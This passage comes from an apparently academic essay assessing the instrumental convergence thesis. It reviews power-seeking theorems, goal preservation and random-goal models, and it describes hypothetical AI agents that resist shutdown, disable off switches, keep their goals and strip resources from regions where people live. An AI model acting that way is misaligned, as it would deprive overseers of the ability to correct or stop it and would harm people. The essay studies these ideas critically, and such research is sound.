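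Gallow also proves something more general. Take any two acts A and B whose expected consequences differ. Infinitely many possible desires make A the more rational choice, and infinitely many make B more rational. The reason is easy to see from the difference in expected utility:

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ [P_A(o) − P_B(o)] × U(o)

If the probabilities differ, an agent could value each outcome at P_A(o) − P_B(o). The expected utility of A minus that of B is then a sum of squares, which is positive, so this agent prefers A. Reversing the sign of every utility gives an agent that prefers B, and small changes to either agent's utilities don't change its preference.

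The result makes the existential reading nearly uninformative, because some possible agent would seek resources and another would burn them. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the space of possible minds is so large that universal claims about them have many chances to be false and existential claims have many chances to be true. Counting goals doesn't help, since infinitely many favour gathering resources and infinitely many oppose it. Comparing the two sets requires a measure. If the measure gives every utility function the same weight as its negative, then for any two fixed gambles, the functions that prefer the first have exactly the same total weight as those that prefer the second.

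Gallow says explicitly that his examples and proof don't challenge Bostrom's thesis, which concerns what is likely. If the claim is about a majority of goals, one exception has almost no weight. It is one string among Arbital's more than 10^301, and its weight is zero under the usual ways of spreading probability over a continuous space of utility functions. A counterexample can still matter if it represents a large family of goals. The agent that fetches milk is one of many with an urgent and limited task, and the majority claim would fail if such goals carried more than half of the weight.

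Philosophers of language call sentences without quantifiers generics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* observes that "ravens are black" doesn't answer the question of how many ravens are black. "Dogs are mammals" seems to require that all dogs are, while "ticks carry Lyme disease" is acceptable although most ticks don't carry it. According to Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, it is very far from clear what "birds fly" means, given that penguins don't. On what he calls the inductivist view, it means that a sufficient number of birds fly. Other theories explain its meaning by a rule or an underlying structure instead of a number. Two people could therefore agree that "advanced agents seek resources" for different reasons, one because they have estimated the share of goals for which this holds and the other because they see how resources widen what an agent can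 do. They could then have quite different expectations about the next agent they meet.

Scientists similarly qualify claims with "ceteris paribus", or "other things being equal", as when an economist says that, other things being equal, a higher price reduces demand. *Generic Generalizations in Science* argues that many generalisations which philosophers have treated as ceteris paribus laws are really generics, partly because the two support similar inferences. Under either name, the convergence claim could become impossible to refute. Arbital allows for exceptions where some special case makes another strategy better, and every agent that leaves resources alone could be counted afterwards as a special case. The claim has content only if its supporters describe the exceptions in advance and give some idea of their weight. Arbital does describe one exception, an agent that is penalised for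 its impact on the world and whose goals need only a bounded effort in a bounded region. It argues that few utility functions in a simple language would have both features.

"By default" has several meanings too. *Generics Articulate Default Generalizations* (Leslie 2012) connects generics with the way people generalise by default, which is a matter of human psychology. In logic, a default is a conclusion that we accept but may withdraw when we learn more. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we infer that it flies, and we withdraw that inference when we learn that it is a penguin. Information about how a machine was made should likewise take priority over a default inference about its goals.

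In engineering, the default is what happens if nobody prevents it. Arbital uses the word in this sense when it warns that a failed attempt to build a low-impact agent will revert to the default. This is a causal claim, and it doesn't follow from the fact that most possible goals would lead to the default behavior. Similarly, most ways of arranging a car's parts make a heap of metal, but it doesn't follow that a car will turn into a heap when its brakes fail.

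### Whether power is useful by definition

Tarsney quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's claim that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Gallow thinks such a claim can be trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively with no downside, it is bound to be useful. But birthday candles with no downside are bound to be useful too, and we shouldn't conclude from this that superintelligent machines will carry them. This definition also ties power to the agent's ends, so without knowing a machine's ends, we could not tell what power would look like for it, or whether humanity would lose if the machine gained it.

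Other writers define power as having more options. Under that definition, the claim that power is useful is no longer tautological or certain. Gallow points out that choosing among more options takes more effort, that it can be sensible to prefer a curated list, and that other people may resent someone who has more options than they do.

Tarsney replies with a definition of power that does not mention the agent's ends. Suppose an agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing gives it more power if it can then still bring about every lottery (an assignment of probabilities to outcomes) that it could before, and at least one more. It follows that an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely than not to cross. Tarsney grants that this result is elementary but denies that it is a tautology, except in the sense that every mathematical truth might be one.

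He says the result is interesting because some agents would accept a loss or run a risk to get across, and because it covers several items on the usual list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, so if a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, surviving can't reduce its options. Free information can't reduce them either, because the agent can always ignore it.

This answers the charge of emptiness, but we still need a factual premise about which real things confer power in Tarsney's sense. He says it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that money, energy and computing power help with any end whatever, and that real options can rarely, if ever, be ranked by power in this sense, because nearly every action closes off something that another would have left open. We can define power so that it is always useful, but then whether a data centre gives an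 agent power is a factual question. If we instead define power as control of things like data centres, we have to establish as a matter of fact that power is useful.

### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

Bostrom's list includes goal preservation because an agent whose goals have changed will do less to achieve its current ones. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Convergence is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are, so its defenders can appeal only to means-rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that abandoning a goal does not violate means-rationality, because the agent does not thereby fail to take a required means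 to any goal it has.

One example comes from the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. She missed no cake on Monday, and by Tuesday eating cake was no longer her goal.

The philosophy of instrumental rationality offers some support for this. Kant wrote that we are "free from the precept if we give up the purpose". Many philosophers hold that someone who intends an end but not the means they believe necessary can become coherent again by dropping the end. If a ruler believes he can stay in power only by killing a rival, he is not rationally required to plan a murder, because he could give up power instead.

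The best reply is that an agent is irrational at the moment it decides not to preserve its goal. A critic in the LessWrong discussion describes Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Her goal will last into the second day only if she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first, and she knows that otherwise the wall will stay unpainted. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and is refusing a necessary means to that, so she is irrational on the first day, not the second.

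Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your goal, but make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because nobody can fail at a goal they no longer have. The critic answers that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, not about avoiding failure. This seems right. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a student who intends to earn a doctorate but has not yet formed an intention to submit the final paperwork. She is not obviously incoherent, since she may trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. Marian can't trust herself in this way, because she knows that she won't form the intention she needs.

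Whether a machine keeps its goal can depend on how it scores its options. For example, a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for two days. On the first day it can also change its goal to baking cakes, without making fewer paperclips that day, and then bake 30 cakes on the second day. If it scores both days by the number of paperclips, keeping its goal scores 20 and switching scores 10, so it keeps the goal. If it scores each day by the goal it will have on that day, keeping still scores 20 but switching scores 10 + 30 = 40, so it switches. If it counts only the first day, both options score 10 and it has no preference.

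Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalised Omohundro's argument for goal preservation and looked for situations where it fails. They concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modification and judges the future by its current utility function. Arbital's definition of convergence builds this in by evaluating each policy with a single U from beginning to end, so the timing problem does not arise for agents of that kind.

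Southan replies in the discussion that the argument is not about any specific utility function. Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually rational and that an AI might keep its goals for reasons unrelated to means-rationality. The remaining disagreement is about how much we assume when we say that an agent has a goal. If having a goal includes judging the future by it, the argument for goal preservation succeeds. If it doesn't, defenders of convergence have to add that assumption, and the thesis then applies to fewer agents.

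*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents that optimise a hypothetical objective which ignores how an interruption would affect their later behaviour. Under the paper's stated assumptions, these agents have no instrumental reason to influence their future reward function, so Omohundro's argument does not apply to them.

Even an agent that judges everything by its current goal will sometimes give that goal up. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximiser that is ordered to care about preserving ecosystems instead. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, it would obey.

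## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The power-seeking theorems concern worlds simple enough to allow proofs instead of estimates. Most of the proofs use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 received t steps from now is worth γ^t. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. To study convergence, researchers keep the states and the rule fixed, vary the reward function, and see which actions remain optimal.

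### Pac-Man and the ghost

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, take their example from the video game Pac-Man, whose hero dies if a ghost catches him. Suppose that a ghost is just to his left. If he goes left he dies, and if he goes right he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. Ignore the game's own points, and let a goal be any assignment of utilities to these three outcomes. One goal gives 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, and Pac-Man serves it best by walking into the ghost. There are six ways to share out the same three numbers:

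| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is best in four of the six cases, the same 67% as in the choice between settling and gathering, and death is best in the other two. The proportion does not depend on the starting utilities. If a utility function makes death the best outcome, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the apple best. Every goal that favours death therefore has two variants of its own that favour survival. The set of all variants of a goal is called its orbit, and here it has six members.

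Now suppose that there are n ways to survive, still only one way to die, and no two outcomes with the same utility. The highest utility falls on death in one out of every n + 1 variants, so the share that favours survival is

n / (n + 1)

With nine ways to survive, the share is 90%, which would meet Arbital's threshold, and with 99 it is 99%. The only fact about death that the calculation uses is that it is one of n + 1 outcomes.

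### Power as average success

Turner had already proved more general results with other colleagues. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state on average. The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would earn from s onwards, and E is the average over reward functions, weighted by their chosen probabilities. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s already, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step, so it stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

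Their main example is a small world in which the agent starts at a junction and can go three ways, none of which leads back. One way leads to a terminal state, which the agent can never leave and which can represent shutdown. The other two lead to a left-hand room and a right-hand room, each with an upper and a lower position. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either position indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay only in the lower one, and if it moves up, it must come back down at the next step.

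Suppose that the reward of every state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In the terminal state the agent receives the same reward R at every step, so V* is R / (1 − γ). Subtracting R and multiplying by the fraction leaves R, whose average is 1/2. In the right-hand room the agent goes to whichever position has the higher reward and stays there. The average of the higher of two such numbers is 2/3, so that is the POWER of either position in the room. The lower position on the left comes in between, with a POWER of

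(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. It falls short of 2/3 because, when the upper position has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only on every other step.

These figures depend on the probabilities. If someone were certain that the agent received a reward of 1 in the terminal state and nothing anywhere else, the terminal state would have a POWER of 1 and both rooms would have none.

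### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues compare states by what the agent could do from each, which avoids settling on one set of probabilities. They define an option as a record of how often a policy would visit each state, with later visits discounted. From the lower position on the left, the agent has two options: it can stay, or it can alternate between the two positions. Exchanging the labels of the two lower positions, and those of the two upper ones, turns both options into options on the right, so the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left. They also include one that the left-hand room lacks, which is to move up and stay there.

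The theorem is that if the options at a state s contain a copy of those at a state s′, then s has more POWER than s′ for "most" probability distributions over reward functions, whatever the discount rate. A companion result covers actions. If going right opens up a set of options that contains a copy of what going left opens up, and the agent has no other way to reach either set, then going right is optimal for "most" distributions. "Most" has an exact meaning here. For every distribution, the theorem compares two numbers of variants in its orbit:

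variants that give s more POWER ≥ variants that give s less POWER

A distribution can put all its weight on a single reward function, so the results cover individual goals too.

This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English. Ties count for neither side and equal counts are enough, so if the two rooms were identical, each would count as better than the other for "most" goals. When one state has an extra option that would be the single best choice for some goal, Turner and colleagues prove that the reverse inequality fails, which guarantees a strict majority in at least one orbit. Each comparison also covers only two states. In most variants the right-hand room beats the left-hand room, and in most variants the left-hand room beats the terminal state, but these may not be the same variants, so it doesn't follow that most variants rank all three places in that order.

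Every variant in an orbit has equal weight, but Turner and colleagues point out that people may be more likely to specify some variants than others. The majority holds in every orbit, so it carries over to the whole space of goals if the measure treats all variants of a goal alike, as Tarsney's does. The theorem gives no reason to adopt such a measure.

### Shutdown and its place in the proof

The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise only their average reward in the long run. Under most reward functions, it isn't optimal for such an agent to stay permanently in any one particular state when others are available. For most goals, for instance, a robot in the middle of a room won't stay on that exact spot forever, though it may pass over it. An agent can't leave a terminal state once it enters, so under most reward functions it is optimal to avoid that state altogether. Turner and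 colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid shutdown wherever a terminal state represents it. In the full game of Pac-Man, for example, immediate death leads to one terminal state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run patterns available.

Turner and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that optimal agents seek POWER by definition. In another small world, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. Going north is nevertheless optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because for most goals the more powerful state is a detour. The theorems about optimal actions therefore need their conditions, which are demanding. The world must have finitely many states and the right symmetries, which irregular randomness can destroy. The agent must be able to see which state it is in and follow an exactly optimal policy. Turner and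 colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Which choosers the theorems cover

The Pac-Man argument uses optimality only to show that if two outcomes swap utilities, an agent that chose one will then choose the other. Many procedures that are far from optimal have the same property, which Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability.

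Let p(X | θ) be the probability that a procedure chooses an outcome in the set X when its settings are θ. The settings could be a utility function, but they could be anything else that one can permute. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that, for every θ,

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ)

The permutation pairs every setting that favours A with a different setting that favours B, so each orbit has at least as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. If there are n such permutations that never produce the same setting twice, each orbit has at least n times as many settings that favour B. B is then at least as likely as A in at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit. Turner and colleagues had conjectured something similar for optimal policies, and the later paper proves it. By this result, if going right leads to 500 times as many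 options as going left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

In the Pac-Man example, a minimiser, which picks the outcome with the lowest utility, passes the test. Death has the lowest utility in two of the six variants, so the minimiser survives in the other four, as many as the maximiser does. A satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes that are good enough, also passes, but its result is weaker. With a threshold of 3, it always survives in the two variants where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both clear the threshold, so it is as likely to die as to live, and the n/(n + 1) bound includes these ties.

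A procedure that ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random also passes, since it survives with probability 2/3 whatever its settings. So does one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. A procedure that always dies fails, because changing its settings never changes its choice. But one that always takes the cherry passes, because it has no settings that favour death and so satisfies the condition vacuously.

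An agent can therefore be retargetable without pursuing a goal. A random chooser "tends to survive" only in the sense that two of the three outcomes involve survival. A maximiser that wanted the cherry would take a long detour to reach it, whereas the random chooser has no preference among the outcomes. The theorem covers both, so we can't infer from it what either would give up to survive. Dropping the assumption that the agent optimises extends the result to more agents, but the argument about danger requires agents that persist when someone gets in their way, and that assumption then needs a separate justification.

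The random chooser is more capable than it sounds, however, because it picks a final outcome at random and then brings that outcome about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random. A procedure has to be competent before changing its settings can make it bring about a different outcome.

Turner and Tadepalli's longer example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more game screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that could reach any screen within 1,000 steps, and chose the one with the highest reward, would leave the room for most reward functions. DQN, an early algorithm for training game-playing neural networks, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items cannot retarget it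 to the outside. If a better algorithm produced an agent that stayed in the room for a key, swapping the key and sword rewards and retraining would produce one that left to fetch a sword. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods tend to be more retargetable, and they speculate that sufficiently advanced ones will, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world.

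In that speculation, the training process is the retargetable procedure, and it produces the agent that seeks power. The theorem would apply if swapping two rewards during training reliably swapped what the trained agent pursued. A theorem about permutations cannot establish whether this holds for a large neural network, because that depends on how training works.

The result also depends on whether the settings reward outcomes or the moves themselves. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves. Suppose that all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. If the settings reward moves, 80% of the variants favour one of the four fatal moves. If the settings reward outcomes, most variants favour staying alive, and therefore climbing down. Both counts are correct, but they give opposite predictions about the same player. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability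 over moves less worrying and less useful in practice than retargetability over outcomes.

### A theorem about taking resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives an older result about resources that doesn't involve counting goals. It models a universe divided into separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each, and its actions may consume or produce resources. Its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region. More resources only add to the actions the agent can take, so in this model they can never make it worse off.

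A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that always returns whatever the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but later return it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about such plans.

The first two theorems concern a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's utility. If a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region, though others might leave it alone. If the resources from the cheap lunch would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

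The third theorem extends this to a region that the agent does care about. Let Δu be the difference between the utilities of the region's best and worst states. Every optimal strategy extracts resources there if

gain in the other regions > Δu

For example, an agent might achieve a utility of 100 elsewhere without a region's resources and 130 with them. If the region's own state can change the agent's utility by at most 20, the agent will extract the resources. If the state can change its utility by as much as 50, the theorem does not apply, and the agent may or may not leave the region alone.

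"Extracts resources" here means that the agent takes at least one action that yields something new. The picture of an agent stripping a region bare comes from an illustration called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about a region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to use the energy on, it burns all the bits there or all but one. If it does care, it leaves at most one 0, and the rest end up as 1s or burnt. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that if people lived in the region, their preferences would probably go unmet in either case.

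Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the proofs as easy, and say they will seem trivial to people who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are conditional statements about a single agent with a given utility function. Benson-Tilsen and Soares interpret them as showing that most agents will have a strong incentive to take resources, but the theorems can't establish this because they involve no measure over goals. Applying them to the Earth also requires showing that an agent would gain more resources by taking the Earth's than it would use in doing so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that it would, because each square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and carries, on average, about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in living matter. This energy estimate leaves out what people might do to increase the resources an agent would have to use. In the model, an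 agent trades with people as long as trade brings in more than force does.

The model's agent also stands outside the universe it acts on and always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can represent the agent's death only crudely, as the loss of all its useful actions, and that the model may reveal little about which strategies an agent with limited abilities would find.

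Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results plausible but unsurprising. As an example, he writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He adds that the weight on the human region is an input to the model, so designers could set it high and the agent would then move resources into that region from others. This is less reassuring than it looks, because in the Bit Universe a high weight makes the agent fill the region with 1s, whatever its inhabitants would have preferred. Designers would have to make the agent value the right states of the region, not just give the region a high weight. But Thorstad is correct that the theorems offer no evidence about whether designers would succeed.

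### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

Thorstad's more general objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems support a premise other than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (the claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently). Turner and colleagues' results most naturally support what he calls Shutdown Avoidance, the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will probably resist being switched off. Shutdown Avoidance is a good answer to the suggestion that we could always turn a dangerous machine off. But it assumes that the machine is dangerous, so it gives no reason to expect machines to be dangerous in the first place.

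Extrapolating from their results, Turner and colleagues expect far-sighted optimal agents to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they label this a conjecture. They also write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek POWER disempower others. They and Thorstad therefore agree on what the theorems prove.

Thorstad considers two ways of closing the gap. The first is to argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open might take resources from people because people could use them to close options off. He replies, drawing on Gallow, that disempowering people might also close off options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with. And even an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is to treat the search for POWER as dangerous in itself. But POWER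 is only a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and such a position is also useful to an agent that wants to save the whales or drink green tea. In an example from Turner and colleagues that fits this reply, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase immediately would reduce the robot's options, so their result suggests that optimal robots would tend to avoid breaking it, which counts as seeking power in the formal sense.

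The example contains a terminal state and routes that avoid it, but no people, so it doesn't show that a machine would take away people's ability to correct it. A defender of the theorems could draw that conclusion from the machine's resistance to shutdown, and Turner and colleagues do, writing that agents of the kind they study "would generally stop us from deactivating them" if they could. But a real machine could avoid shutdown by disabling its off switch, or by working so well that nobody wanted to use the switch, and the theorem doesn't favour either. Which serves the machine's goal better depends on how closely its operators are watching, what they want from it and what would happen if it defied them.

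Thorstad also raises two objections to the counting itself. A designer could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, and facts about an agent's permuted goals may reveal little about the agent.

### Turner's reassessment

Alexander Turner has changed his interpretation of his theorems. He first defended studying optimal policies as a useful simplification, like a physics problem about a spherical cow. A critic objected that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complicated and take infinite computing power to find, so, like a cheat sheet, it was different from skill rather than a simplified version of it. Turner has since written that the critic was right and that not listening was a serious error. He still finds the theorems informative, but as results about the utility functions inside an agent, which score outcomes in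 the terms the agent uses to plan, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function.

The difference matters because a trained agent doesn't necessarily aim at its reward. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that reward changes the network during training, and so affects how it behaves in new situations, but doesn't ensure that the network will maximise reward there. Thorstad mentions an agent that programmers rewarded for opening chests with keys. It also learned to collect keys, and when keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. A theorem about optimal policies for the chest reward would not have described this agent.

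Turner later interpreted R in the formulas as the agent's own scores. Under this interpretation, the theorems apply to planners that foresee several outcomes and choose among them by score. For most permutations of those scores, such a planner will prefer plans that keep it running. Because retargetability covers imperfect planners, the argument doesn't assume that the agent finds the best possible policy. But the reward functions that programmers could have written can no longer be treated as the goals that agents could have. Making a forecast from the theorem therefore requires knowing whether training produces planners of this kind and which scores it tends to give them, a question that Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár took up in 2023.

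## What follows for agents with randomly drawn goals

Turner and colleagues' theorems describe agents that collect discounted rewards as they move between states. Tarsney points out that this setup already assumes something about an agent's final goals, and that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems assume a lot about the agent's surroundings. Tarsney and Gallow ask a more general question about what a rational agent would probably do if we knew nothing about what it wanted. Both represent this ignorance by drawing the agent's goals at random, but in different ways.

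### An agent with random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He uses "world" to mean a complete way that things might turn out, and he represents Sia's desires by a function D that gives each world a number. Sia performs whichever act has the highest expected utility. We don't know D, so we spread our probabilities over the possibilities under three conditions:

1. We expect every world to satisfy Sia's desires to the same degree, μ.
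2. A world is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
3. Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

In any one-off decision, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer act A to act B or B to A. If its only options are to seize a power station or leave it alone, and no further choices follow, there is a 50% chance that it prefers each one. A bias can appear only when Sia has more than two options or will make more choices later.

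Gallow also has to decide how much detail a world contains. Suppose Sia can bring about any world it likes for certain, or press a button that produces one at random. In what Gallow calls a "small world" decision, a world contains no information about what Sia did. The button is then never the uniquely best choice, because some other act is certain to produce a world that Sia likes at least as much as the random draw. In a "grand world" decision, each world includes the act that led to it, so Sia can have desires about the act itself. It might enjoy not knowing what comes next, which could make the button the best choice. For every act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many possible desires make that act better than all the others.

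Gallow works mainly with grand worlds, because an agent's choices are part of the real world. If Sia is calculating digits of pi and could take a break to use humanity's atoms for something else, he thinks we shouldn't rule out in advance that Sia would rather keep calculating.

### Leaving less to chance

To derive the first of his three biases, Gallow adds the assumption that the values of all the worlds come from the same normal distribution, or bell curve. Let P_A(W) be the probability of world W if Sia performs act A. Our uncertainty about how much Sia will value A, measured as a standard deviation, is then proportional to

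‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

This is 1 if A's result is certain, and 1/2 if A leads to one of four equally likely worlds. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over several worlds, and averages are less often extreme than single values. An act whose result is certain is therefore more likely to be excellent by Sia's standards. It is also more likely to be terrible, but that doesn't offset the advantage, because Sia chooses only the best act.

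For example, suppose that A leads to one world for certain, while B and C each lead to one of four equally likely worlds, with no world in common among the three options. A has about a 40% chance of being the best option, and B and C have about a 30% chance each. A also has about a 40% chance of being the worst. If Sia had to choose between A and B alone, each would have an even chance of being the better option.

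Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or developing technology generally leaves less to chance. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, since Sia can't know what it will choose once it is smarter. And if Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, the future might be more predictable without it, so a bias towards choices that leave less to chance may even count against survival.

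### Keeping desires and keeping choices

The second bias is towards preserving desires. Suppose Sia will soon choose between prizes a and b. Before that, it can change its desires, and if it does, it will certainly choose a. Three worlds matter:

- Sia changes its desires and gets a.
- Sia keeps its desires and gets a.
- Sia keeps its desires and gets b.

Sia gets the first world if it changes its desires, and whichever of the other two it prefers if it keeps them. If Sia's values for the three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be its favourite, so it keeps its desires with a probability of 2/3. In a small-world version, Sia cares only about the prize. It has a reason to keep its desires if it prefers prize b, and is indifferent between keeping and changing them if it prefers prize a. If it tosses a coin when indifferent, it keeps its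 desires with a probability of 3/4.

Gallow expects the same mechanism to operate in many other decisions, but not all. He confirms only one item on Bostrom's list, desire preservation. His argument assumes that Sia uses its present desires to judge a world in which those desires have changed, which is the assumption at issue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*.

The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of ten days. Each day it can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait, but if it refuses the first nine it must take the last. If the prizes' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, the first prize has a 10% chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. The figure is the same for Pac-Man when he has nine ways to survive and one way to die.

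Gallow derives this bias for two kinds of agent. A "resolute" agent chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it, and nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will choose at each later stage and bases its current choice on that, so it compares the first prize with the best of the rest. The bias is the same for both in this game, but Gallow warns that it may be stronger for one than the other in other decisions.

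### Survival and Russian roulette

An agent with a bias towards having more choices does not necessarily protect its life, even though death would prevent it from making any more. Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. In each round, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps it alive, or play, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again.

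With a limit of ten rounds, Sia has eleven plans: it can take the safe option in any one of the ten rounds, or play every time. Ten of these plans begin by playing, because playing leaves more choices open. If Sia is resolute and equally likely to adopt any plan, the probability that it plays in the first round is 10/11, or about 91%. But if it plays every round, its chance of survival is only (5/6)^10, or about 16%. Gallow adds that a sophisticated Sia would be more cautious, though still biased towards playing.

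This result occurs because the safe option in the game ends all further choice. Outside such games, staying alive usually leaves an agent with more decisions to make, so the example shows that the two biases can favor different options, but not that they usually do.

Gallow's general conclusion about Bostrom's list has a similar limit. He calls the convergence thesis "mostly false" because, for most items on the list, there are decisions in which a randomly drawn Sia is no more likely than not to pursue that item. But Bostrom's claim was about a wide range of situations, and it could hold despite some exceptions. Gallow assigns no probabilities to decisions, so he can't say how common the exceptions are.

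### One plan against a class of plans

A commenter on Gallow's 2023 draft described a decision in which an agent can develop technology and gather resources early and use them later, and expected most agents with random goals to do so. Gallow replied that two of the biases he had identified favor opposite choices here. More plans begin by gaining power, but these plans also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

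The commenter's more serious objection was that the 50% result compares two individual plans. One plan might be a million particular small changes to the world, and the other a single step of improving technology followed by 999,999 particular larger changes. Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. But a convergence claim is about whether the best plan begins with improving technology, and that could be true for nearly all desires even though neither of these two plans is more likely to be preferred.

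The commenter set aside both effects Gallow had mentioned by supposing that every result is certain and that improving technology doesn't change the number of available actions. The commenter still expected agents to favor improving technology, but conceded that this depended "a little" on the distribution over desires.

The share of goals for which an action is best can depend a great deal on the distribution the goals are drawn from. Suppose a machine stands at 0 on a number line and has two turns. It can move one place left or right on each turn, or it can spend the first turn building an engine and then move ten places left or right on the second. Without the engine, it can finish at −2, 0 or 2. With the engine, it can finish at −10 or 10. If its goals concern only where it finishes, and the values of the five positions are independent draws from the same distribution, building the engine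 is best for 40% of goals. But if every goal is to get as far as possible in one direction, left or right, building the engine is best for all of them.

When values are independent, the engine's longer reach is no advantage in itself, because a position ten places away is no more likely to be excellent than one two places away. Other commenters objected to this assumption because worlds that share features should usually have similar values. They seem right about the goals people normally discuss. If an agent likes a world with 1,000 paperclips, it will probably like one with 1,001 about as much. Gallow chose independence as a natural way to represent complete ignorance, but it leaves out the tendency of most recognisable goals to value similar worlds similarly.

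### Weak support for a catastrophic default

Gallow's main target is Bostrom's later suggestion that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine. He argues that none of the three biases strongly supports this.

A future without people might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them could leave a lot to chance because it would depend on how they responded. Removing people might protect Sia's future choices, or it might reduce them, because agents tend to force more decisions on one another. If Sia wants to preserve its desires, it may resist being shut down for modification, but people could still be useful to it in other ways.

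He also stresses that a bias can make an act more likely without making it likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either.

These arguments don't imply that an agent with random desires would be safe. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision with n options, Sia chooses each of them with a probability of at least

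1 / 2^(n − 1)

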